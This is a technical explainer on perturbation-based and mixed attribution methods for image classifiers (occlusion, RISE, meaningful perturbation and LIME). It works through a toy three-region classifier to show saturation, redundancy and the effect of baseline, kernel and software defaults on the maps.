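# Perturbation-based and mixed attribution methods for images: occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

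## What does it mean to say which pixels a classifier used?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list: cat, dog, fire engine and so on. Attribution methods are meant to explain one of these scores by dividing it among the parts of the picture. Each part gets a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to the score. These numbers can be drawn as an attribution map, in which bright areas usually mark the largest contributions. Four widely used methods for images are occlusion, LIME, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP.

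*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, mentions using the maps to debug a network and to show a doctor which part of a medical image led to a model's output, so that the doctor can allow for the model's weaknesses. Both uses require knowing what the numbers in the map measure, which depends on several choices that the map does not show.

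### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) explains that each entry in an ordinary greyscale image is the intensity of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns these numbers into scores.

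A classifier literally uses more or less all the pixels, since every number enters the calculation. People who ask which pixels it used want to know how much the output depends on each one. Even then, the explanation need not lie in particular parts of the image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of important patches explains the prediction.

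The class score is the model's output for the class being explained, and it can be either a logit or a probability. The network's last layer produces one logit per class, which is an unbounded number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k, where z_c is the logit of class c. Logits and probabilities rank the classes in the same order, so they give the same prediction, but the choice between them can make a large difference to the attribution.

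Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, with logits 2 and 0, so the probability of cat is about 0.88. Suppose also that a patch of fur contributes 3 to both logits. Without the fur, the logits would be −1 and −3, but the probability of cat would still be about 0.88, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So the fur contributed 3 to the cat logit, more than the logit's final value, but nothing to the probability. Both results are correct, because the first measures evidence for "cat" and the second measures evidence for "cat rather than dog", which the fur doesn't provide.

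Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, infer from this algebra that two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities around a given image but very different logits. Their logit maps would then be very different too, even though the networks are in practice the same classifier. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) raises the same objection to maps of a single logit, and proposes maps that show why the model favours one class over a competitor.

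The effect also appears on real images. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested a network fine-tuned to tell bird species apart, using photographs on which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. Maps computed from the logits looked much alike for the top two species, while maps computed from the probabilities were almost complementary, with regions that counted for one species counting against the other. They then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favourable to the runner-up. On average, the runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 29% before blurring to 46% with the logit map and 76% with the probability map. These figures come from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's inner layers and is not one of the four methods covered here, but the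 choice of score arises for any method.

There is also a case for explaining the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred it when they generated images to maximise a class's score, because a probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall, and they wanted a picture of the class itself. Practice remains divided. Ribeiro and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues define their methods on probabilities, whereas a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, takes the logit as standard. A map is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which output it explains, so the survey's proposed checklist for attribution studies begins with a statement of that output.

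### One prediction, not the whole model

All four methods are local, meaning that they explain the score of one class on one image. A global explanation would describe what the model does across a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues' paper includes an example of each. Its global technique starts from a blank image and adjusts it until the score for a class such as "goose" is high, which roughly shows how the network represents that class. Its local technique marks the pixels in a particular photograph that most affect the class's score.

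An attribution map supports a local claim about one image, not a global claim about the classifier. If a map of one cow photograph highlights the grass, the grass mattered to that score, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on grass whenever it outputs "cow". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important in one neighbourhood may be unimportant overall, and vice versa. The map also isn't evidence about cows themselves. Sarpong and Commey list this among the errors in published applied work: researchers read attributions as facts about the underlying phenomenon, when they concern a model's output under a particular set of assumptions.

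### Two ways to probe a model

One way to find out what a part of the image contributes is to change it and look at the new score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes these perturbation methods as input-output experiments. They require no knowledge of the model's internals, so anyone who can submit images and read the scores can run them, even on a model behind a company's web service.

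The alternative is to differentiate the class score with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly while the rest stayed fixed. An entry of 0.5 means that raising the number by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005. Because almost all of a network's operations are differentiable, a single backward pass computes all 150,528 entries, whereas changing each number separately would take 150,528 runs. The backward pass requires access to the model's internals.

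Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient directly as a map. They started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value of the gradient across the three colours and drew the result, now commonly known as a saliency map. Where the map has a large value, a small change to the pixel moves the score a lot.

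As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*, a gradient is an infinitesimal perturbation, so the two approaches differ in the size of the change. Perturbation methods make large changes, such as hiding an ear, and run the model on the altered image. The plain gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change and contains no direct information about the effect of larger ones.

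Occlusion and LIME are perturbation methods because they use only the model's outputs. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP are harder to categorize. Captum, an open-source library that implements all four, lists these two as gradient methods in its *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, and they do need a differentiable model. But both compute gradients at images between the original and a reference, not just at the original, to account for a large change. Integrated gradients does this along a path, while GradientSHAP uses random sampling and an average based on Shapley values, a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Both can fairly be called "mixed" because they use gradients to explain a large difference, like the one occlusion measures.

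| Method | Needs from the model | Procedure in brief | Stand-in for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | Cover one patch at a time and record the change in class score | Fill |
| LIME | Outputs | Hide random sets of regions and fit a simple model to the resulting scores | Fill |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Add up gradients along a path of images that ends at the input | One baseline |
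| GradientSHAP | Gradients | Average gradients at random points between reference images and noisy copies of the input | Several baselines |

### What stands in for a missing pixel

The table includes the last column because a pixel cannot be left out of an image. The network's input must have a value for every pixel, and any value represents some colour. Zero, for example, is black, which could also be the colour of a cat in the image.

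But a contribution only makes sense in comparison with an absence. Sundararajan and colleagues tie this to how people assign blame, since when we call something a cause, we implicitly consider what would have happened without it. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest choosing the reference for this comparison by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They chose an all-black image for handwritten digits because every digit has a black background, but there is no equally obvious blank reference for a photograph of a street.

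The perturbation methods and the mixed methods use their stand-ins differently, so the two kinds need separate names. A fill is what occlusion or LIME puts in place of a hidden region while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. It might be grey, black, a blur, or content from an image generator. A baseline is an entire reference image, such as a completely black picture, and integrated gradients and GradientSHAP explain how the score changes between it and the input. Software does not always keep this distinction; Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* use "baseline" for occlusion's fill as well.

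The choice of baseline affects the attribution even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each number half the credit, because changing either one alone leaves the product at 0. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second number differs from the input, so it gets all the credit.

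Replacing pixels with a stand-in may also produce an out-of-distribution image, one unlike those the model was trained on. If the score drops when a grey square covers part of a photograph, the square may have hidden important evidence, or it may have confused a network that was not trained on images with grey squares. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this doubt about tests that alter the most highly ranked pixels, but it also applies to methods that hide regions. It applies to some extent to the mixed methods too, because a half-faded photograph is not a typical training image.

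The plain gradient avoids these problems, since it involves no stand-in. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a limitation because the gradient describes the score's behaviour only at the input itself, not over a wider range of inputs. A very small classifier is enough to show what can go wrong.

### A classifier with three regions

Imagine an image with just three regions. Regions 1 and 2 each contain one of an animal's eyes, and region 3 is background. Each has a presence, written x1, x2 and x3, between 0 and 1. A presence of 1 means that the region appears as in the photograph, 0 means that its stand-in has replaced it completely, and 0.5 is an even blend. The class score for "cat" is

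f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3.

The score can exceed 1, so it behaves like a logit rather than a probability. The first term adds up the evidence from the eyes but caps it at 1, so when one eye is fully visible, the other is redundant. The background adds a little, perhaps because cats in the training photographs often sat on sofas.

| | Background hidden | Background shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes hidden | 0 | 0.2 |
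| One eye shown | 1 | 1.2 |
| Both eyes shown | 1 | 1.2 |

The input to explain is the complete photograph, (1, 1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The score f rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 for the photograph. Since the eyes alone account for a score of 1, a reader might expect a map to give them most of the credit.

The plain gradient is 0 for both eyes, x1 and x2. At the input, x1 + x2 equals 2, well above the cap, so fading either eye slightly leaves the first term at exactly 1. The background term has no cap, and its rate of change is 0.2. The gradient at the input is therefore (0, 0, 0.2), and a saliency map of this image would highlight the sofa but not the cat.

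This is called saturation. Once enough evidence is present, the class score flattens, and the gradient there is near zero no matter how much the evidence contributed to the score. The derivative is correct, but it measures the effect of tiny changes to the finished photograph, not where the score of 1.2 came from. When each eye has a presence of only 0.25, their sum is below the cap and the gradient is (1, 1, 0.2).

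The cap is also realistic, because it takes only one rectified linear unit, the most common building block of image networks. This unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and min(1, x1 + x2) is 1 minus such a unit applied to 1 − x1 − x2. Smooth functions saturate as well. Sarpong and Commey's example is 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. Softmax adds some saturation too. Lerma and Lucas's formulas imply that the gradient of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A gradient map of the probability therefore tends to fade when the classifier is most confident, so Lerma and Lucas suggest using logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path.

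Shrikumar and colleagues used the capped pair of inputs to criticize perturbation methods as much as gradients. Taking a bigger step does not by itself solve the problem, because hiding one eye while the other stays visible still leaves the score at 1.2.

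## What does covering part of an image reveal?

Occlusion tests a region directly by covering it, running the classifier again and measuring how far the class score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the technique for convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it.

### Sliding a patch over the photograph

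The classifier first scores the untouched photograph x, which gives f(x). The fill then replaces a square patch in one corner, and the classifier scores the altered image. The attribution of that patch, P, is the drop in score:

a(P) = f(x) − f(x with P filled).

The patch moves a fixed number of pixels at a time, called the stride, until it has covered every part of the image. A positive a(P) means the patch hid evidence for the class, and a negative one means the score rose because the patch hid evidence against it. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) used a variant of occlusion that averages over several sampled fills. In a photograph of a cockatoo, they found that the bird's face supported the class "cockatoo" and parts of its body counted against it. They suspected that the network took the body as evidence for its second choice, white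 wolf.

If the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and each pixel gets the average of a(P) over all the patches that contained it. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, 16 patches cover a pixel well inside the image, but only one covers a pixel in the corner. Averaging makes the map smoother, but it also spreads credit to nearby pixels. A bit of blank wall beside a cat's ear gets some of the ear's credit because many of the same patches cover both. The procedure has changed little since 2013. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses the same averaging, with a 5-by-5 window and a stride of 1.

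Most of the computation goes into forward passes, meaning runs of the network from image to scores. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch at stride 8 has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions across and 25 down, so the map takes 625 passes, plus one for the original image. Halving the stride to 4 raises the 625 to 2,401, and a stride of 1 raises it to 37,249. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once, but a large number can still take a long time. Zintgraf and colleagues moved a 10-pixel window to every position and tried 10 fills at each, which comes to more than 460,000 passes. This took between 20 and 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network.

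### Object or surroundings?

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network that labels a photograph correctly locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and moved a grey square across three test photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the activity of one feature map, the grid of responses that a single filter produces across the image. This was the map in the last convolutional layer with the strongest response to the uncovered photograph.

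One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The network still predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but the probability of that label dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Covering the face also reduced the activity of the strongest feature map.

In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map and the class score depended on different parts of the image. For a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" depended most on the wheel. For a picture of an Afghan hound with other objects in it, the strongest map responded to faces, while the class score depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier combining many feature maps, so the most active one needn't matter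 most to the score.

In the 2014 conference version, Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and does not use only the broad scene. The three photographs support that, though they are a small sample and don't rule out some use of context. The earlier version also reports a test in which they covered the same facial part, such as the left eye, in five pictures of dogs. Covering the same part changed the fifth layer more consistently from dog to dog than covering random parts did, which suggests the network represents an eye in a similar way across photographs. Most of this difference had gone by the seventh layer.

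### What the settings decide

The patch size determines what counts as one part of the image. A 10-pixel patch might test a whisker and a 100-pixel patch a whole face. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues covered one image with grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that hiding a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs in the resulting map were hard to interpret. Very large windows gave blurry maps, so they chose 10 pixels as a compromise. They also noted that the maps for larger windows were not simply averages of the maps for smaller ones. A review of medical uses, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), describes the same trade-off,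 in which large masks can remove several features at once and small ones can amplify noise.

The stride matters less. It sets the cost and how finely the positions sample the image, but not what each measurement means.

Studies differ in whether they use the logit or the probability, and the choice changes what the map means. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability, whereas *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines occlusion with the logit. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two on a photograph whose top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps looked alike, while the probability maps highlighted the ears, which distinguished one kind from the others. The fill can also affect the result, since the network may react to the grey square itself.

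### When one part can stand in for another

Occlusion fails on the three-region classifier from the previous section, f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3. Hiding either eye leaves the score at 1.2, while hiding the background lowers it to 1.0. The attributions are (0, 0, 0.2), so only the background appears to matter. Yet hiding both eyes together lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.2. A patch large enough to cover both eyes would show this effect, so changing the patch size can change the map completely.

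Real classifiers behave like this too. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) removed a zebra's head from a photograph and ran five well-known networks on the result. The probability of "zebra" did not fall by as much as 0.01 in any of them, presumably because plenty of stripes remained. Using logits instead of probabilities did not always help. In another example, a map made with Zintgraf and colleagues' method marked the grass around a tiger as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that, as in the toy example, hiding part of the tiger made little difference, so the small drop from hiding some grass stood out.

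These are single photographs, but larger searches suggest that redundancy is common. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) looked for minimal sets of patches that are enough on their own for a confident classification. ImageNet photographs had on average about two such sets with no patch in common, and about five if any two sets could share one patch. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 7-by-7 grid, for sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. It found more than one set in only about 30% of images, even when sets could share a patch. The two results are hard to reconcile, but even the lower one means that a network can often reach its answer from a second set of patches.

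While occlusion gives too little credit to parts of the input that can replace each other, it gives too much to parts that affect the output only in combination. For example, a model that multiplies two numbers outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Setting either number to 0 lowers the output to 0, so occlusion gives each number an attribution of 1. The attributions add up to 2, which is twice the model's output.

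Both errors arise because a(P) is a single marginal contribution, the difference a patch makes when everything else is visible. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion this way and add that it is unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, but the toy classifier is a counterexample. Each eye would still get 0 even if the two eyes appeared independently of each other across photographs, because the redundancy is in the formula for the score, not in the data.

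A part's contribution can be very different when other parts are missing. In the toy example, an eye adds 1 to the score if the other eye is hidden. Real networks can be less orderly. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a set of pixels that is enough for the answer "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the answer to "newt".

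To address this, Gu and Tresp classify each patch on its own, enlarged to fill the input. In the toy example, showing one region at a time gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, so the eyes rank highest. But this also measures only one marginal contribution, that of adding a region to an otherwise empty image, and it would give both numbers in the multiplication model a score of 0.

Ancona and colleagues tested how well the effects of removing single features, such as pixels, predict the effect of removing several together. They removed random sets of features and compared the change in score with the sum of the features' separate occlusion attributions. The correlation fell steadily as the sets grew, in every experiment. They still recommend occlusion for identifying the few most important features. They also proved that none of the methods they compared, including integrated gradients, can predict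 the effect of every joint removal unless the model behaves linearly. No attributions could do so in the toy example, because the eyes would each need 0 to match the single removals but a total of 1.0 to match the joint one.

### Random masks

One way round the problem is to hide many regions at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's attribution as the average class score over all the masks that leave it visible:

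S(i) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1].

Here M is a random mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one, ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E is the average over masks. RISE estimates this by adding up a large sample of masks, each weighted by the score of its masked image, and dividing the sum by the number of masks times the average mask value.

Suppose each region of the toy image is visible with probability one half. The average score is 1.1 when the first eye is visible, 1.1 when the second is and 0.95 when the background is. The eyes now rank above the background because, for each eye, half of the masks hide the other one, so its effect can be measured without the other. Only the differences between regions are informative, because a region that contributes nothing would still get 0.85, the average over all eight masks.

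To make each mask, RISE draws a 7-by-7 grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the image size and crops it at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues chose this over switching pixels on and off independently because they were concerned that scattered changes could make the score swing erratically, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. On a 224-pixel image each cell is 32 pixels wide, so RISE still effectively has a patch size.

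RISE maps can show which part of an image led to a mistake. When the network ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues also compared RISE with ordinary occlusion on ImageNet by deleting pixels in order of attribution, highest first. With ResNet-50, the average class probability during deletion was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for a sliding 64-pixel window, where lower is better. But RISE used 8,000 masks, while the window has only 441 positions at their stride of 8, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE requires more computation and that sampling sometimes leaves noise in the map, especially when objects differ in size.

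### Learned masks

A more targeted approach is to search for the one mask that matters most. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, objected that covering fixed regions one by one misses their joint effects. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the class score while hiding as little of the image as possible. The search minimizes

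λ · (amount hidden) + (class score of the altered image),

where λ sets the price of hiding each part. With λ = 0.3 in the toy example, the totals are:

| Regions hidden | Class score | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| One eye | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Background | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| One eye and background | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Both eyes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

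The best mask hides exactly the two eyes, which occlusion had scored at 0.

A real image has too many possible masks to list, so Fong and Vedaldi improve one mask gradually, over 300 steps, by following the gradient of the total. This is faster than testing thousands of random masks, but it requires access to the model's gradients, which occlusion and RISE do not. Saturation could also stall the search. In the complete toy photograph, fading an eye slightly doesn't lower the score, so the score's gradient wouldn't guide the search from there. Fong and Vedaldi therefore start with a central disc hidden, just large enough to lower the score by 99% as much as blurring the whole image would.

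An unrestricted search tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the network. One such mask had fine swirls around the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of hiding a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn a coarse mask, penalize abrupt changes within it and shift the image slightly at random during the search. With these restrictions, the mask for a "chocolate sauce" photograph covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand to check, the spoon did matter more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars. The method often failed to produce a clear mask for very small objects.

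Fong and Vedaldi also describe a preservation game, which looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. In the toy, one eye is enough, so the best mask keeps one and discards the other. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) found this behaviour in extremal perturbation, a later method that fixes the mask's area in advance. When either of two patches in an image was enough to produce the same output, the method usually selected only one.

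## How does LIME turn random masks into an explanation?

LIME, like RISE, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image. RISE then averages the scores for each pixel, whereas LIME fits a simple formula that predicts the class score from which regions are visible, and uses its coefficients as the attributions. LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a model's outputs, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for text too, with words in place of image regions.

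### From photograph to surrogate model

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as part of a cat's ear or a stretch of carpet. A person can make sense of a list of patches but not of 150,528 separate pixel values, and there are far fewer patches to switch on and off. A mask is then a list of ones and zeros, written z′, with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one, so the mask for the complete photograph is all ones.

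LIME draws many such masks at random. For each one, it replaces the hidden superpixels with a fill, runs the classifier on the result and records the class score. In an example from the tutorial *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, hiding the superpixels on a parrot's head lowers the probability of the top class from 0.833 to 0.648. This comparison is occlusion with an irregular patch. But most of LIME's masks hide many superpixels at once, so no single result shows how much any one of them contributed. LIME therefore estimates each superpixel's contribution from all the results together.

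Some masks leave the photograph nearly intact and others remove almost everything. LIME gives more weight to the masked images that are closer to the original, using an exponential kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the photograph, z is the masked image, D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width. The photograph has weight 1, an image at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.018.

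The last ingredient is the surrogate model, a simple model g that imitates the classifier f on these images. For pictures it is a weighted sum of the entries of z′, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize the weighted squared loss

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over all the sampled masks. A large positive coefficient means that, across the masks, the class score tended to be higher when that superpixel was visible.

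This is one case of a more general objective. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the model g, from some family of simple models, that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where Ω measures how complicated g is. The family could be decision trees, with Ω as the depth of the tree. For linear models, they set Ω to zero if at most K coefficients are non-zero and to infinity otherwise, which is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the best K superpixels exactly would mean comparing too many combinations, so they use an approximation with two stages. The lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, selects K superpixels. Least squares then estimates the coefficients of those K without the penalty.

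### The guitar and the Labrador

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, using Google's Inception network. The network's three most probable labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME explains each class separately, so they produced three pictures. With K set to 10, each picture showed the superpixels favouring its class and greyed out the rest.

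The explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on acoustic and electric guitars. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the network's mistake was reasonable and that seeing the explanation should increase a person's trust in the network. The example shows different parts of one photograph supporting different labels, which a single map could not show. But it is only one picture, and the main evidence for the explanation is that it looks sensible. The fretboard could also raise the scores of both guitars equally, which would explain why the network recognized a guitar but not why it ranked electric above acoustic.

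LIME took about 10 minutes to explain each Inception prediction. With 5,000 samples, it took less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, so nearly all of the 10 minutes went into running the Inception network.

### What the public code does instead

Most people who use LIME on images use the authors' *lime package*, whose defaults differ from the procedure in the paper at almost every step. The package did not yet support image classifiers when a blog post titled *LIME* presented the method in April 2016. Its documentation lists most of the current defaults, and the rest are in the code.

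| Step | Paper | Public image code, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Masks | Random number of visible regions | Each region visible with probability 1/2 |
| Fill | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Number of masks | No fixed number | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean distance for images | Cosine distance between masks |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/(2ν²)), with ν = 0.25 |
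| Fit | Lasso selects K regions, then least squares | Ridge regression on all regions |
| Regions shown | K = 10 in the guitar example | The 5 with the largest positive coefficients |

Quickshift groups pixels by both colour and position. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) observed that it produced an average of about 60 superpixels per photograph. Ridge regression is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui treat this penalty as negligible when there are 1,000 masks and at most about 100 superpixels.

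The change of fitting method also changes what the picture leaves out. In the paper's version, the surrogate approximates the classifier using only K superpixels. The software's default limit is 100,000 features, so in practice every superpixel gets a coefficient, and the limit of five applies only when the software draws the picture. A reader who sees five highlighted regions can't tell whether the sixth was nearly as important, or whether another region counted strongly against the class. The coefficients are available, and the software can also draw the negative ones. By default, it explains the five most probable classes, using the same 1,000 masked images for each.

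A study that reports only that it "used LIME" therefore leaves much of the method unspecified. The choice of distance alone can affect the result. Under the Euclidean distance, hiding a large, bright region moves the image further from the original than hiding a small, dull one. The cosine distance compares only the lists of ones and zeros, so hiding a region that covers half the sky counts the same as hiding one that covers a button.

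### The three-region classifier again

With three regions there are only eight masks, so the toy classifier f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.2·x3 needs no random sampling. If all eight masks have equal weight, least squares gives the surrogate

g = 0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.2·z3.

Each coefficient here is the average score with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. For the first eye, these averages are 1.1 and 0.6. LIME gives the eyes more credit than the background, whereas occlusion gave the eyes none.

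The 1.1 also appeared in the RISE calculation, and that is no coincidence. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when all masks count equally and each region is visible half the time, the coefficient of region j is

2 · (E[f | region j visible] − E[f]).

RISE uses the first average as its attribution. With equal weights, LIME subtracts the overall average, which is part of every region's RISE score, and doubles what is left. In the toy example the overall average is 0.85, so LIME gives 2 × (1.1 − 0.85) = 0.5. On real images the two methods still differ, because RISE hides soft-edged cells of a shifting grid and LIME hides superpixels.

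Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME had a similar advantage over removing features one at a time when they tested text classifiers that used at most 10 words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. Removing words one by one worked much worse on decision trees than on a linear classifier, because removing one word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

The surrogate only approximates the classifier. For the complete photograph it gives 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.45, but the real score is 1.2. A sum of separate contributions can't represent a cap, so the least-squares fit spreads the error across the masks. The surrogate is 0.25 too high when both eyes are visible or both are hidden, and 0.25 too low when exactly one is visible.

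Proximity weights are meant to improve the fit near the photograph. Suppose each hidden region multiplies a mask's weight by k, a number between 0 and 1. Showing an eye adds 1 to the score if the other eye is hidden and nothing if it is visible. The masks with the other eye hidden have k/(1 + k) of the total weight, so the eye's coefficient is k/(1 + k).

| k | Each eye | Background | Intercept | Surrogate for the full photograph |
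|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 |

Further down the table, the surrogate's score for the photograph gets closer to the correct one, and the eyes' coefficients fall. At k = 0.25 all three regions tie. Below that the background ranks first, and as k shrinks towards 0 the coefficients approach (0, 0, 0.2), the same values that occlusion gives. The intercept absorbs the eyes' contribution, so when k is close to 0 the surrogate predicts a score of 1 for an image with everything hidden, while the classifier gives 0.

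These rows correctly describe the classifier in neighbourhoods of different sizes. In a very small neighbourhood, the eyes really are redundant. The kernel width therefore helps determine what the attributions mean, as patch size does for occlusion.

### How local is "local"?

LIME is local because it explains a single image and its fit gives more weight to masked images that resemble the original. The pixel changes can still be large, since each superpixel is either fully visible or completely replaced. The plain gradient is local in a stricter sense, as it measures only the effect of very small pixel changes, so it misses evidence that has saturated.

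The software's default settings are less local than the name suggests. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that, with the cosine distance, a mask's weight depends only on the share t of superpixels that it hides. At the default kernel width the weight is

exp(−8 · (1 − √(1 − t))²).

A mask that hides a tenth of the superpixels has weight 0.98, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides three quarters has 0.14. The weight falls slowly as more superpixels are hidden, and how the masks are sampled matters even more. If each of 60 superpixels is visible with probability 1/2, about 97% of masks hide between 22 and 38 of them, and the chance that a mask hides 10 or fewer is below one in ten million. The first of the code's 1,000 samples is always the untouched photograph, but nearly all the others have roughly half their content missing.

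In practice, the surrogate describes how the classifier treats half-hidden photographs. When about half of the 60 superpixels are hidden, hiding one more reduces a mask's weight by only about 5%, which corresponds to a k of 0.95. If the toy's two eyes were two of the 60 superpixels, each would get a coefficient of about 0.49, almost what it would get if all masks had equal weight. This is why LIME can credit redundant evidence that occlusion misses. However, LIME also depends heavily on images unlike any the classifier was trained on, a problem that a later section discusses.

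With the same width, the kernel is much more local when there are few superpixels, because hiding one of them is a bigger step. In the three-region toy example, it gives the eyes about 0.23 each and the background 0.19.

The LIME paper's own sampling method produces some masked images that are closer to the original photograph. It first picks at random how many regions to draw. If each draw picks a new region, about one mask in ten hides fewer than a tenth of the regions.

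### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways LIME can fail. First, the interpretable features may be inadequate, as in the earlier sepia example, where no list of superpixels can express the reason for the prediction. Second, if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

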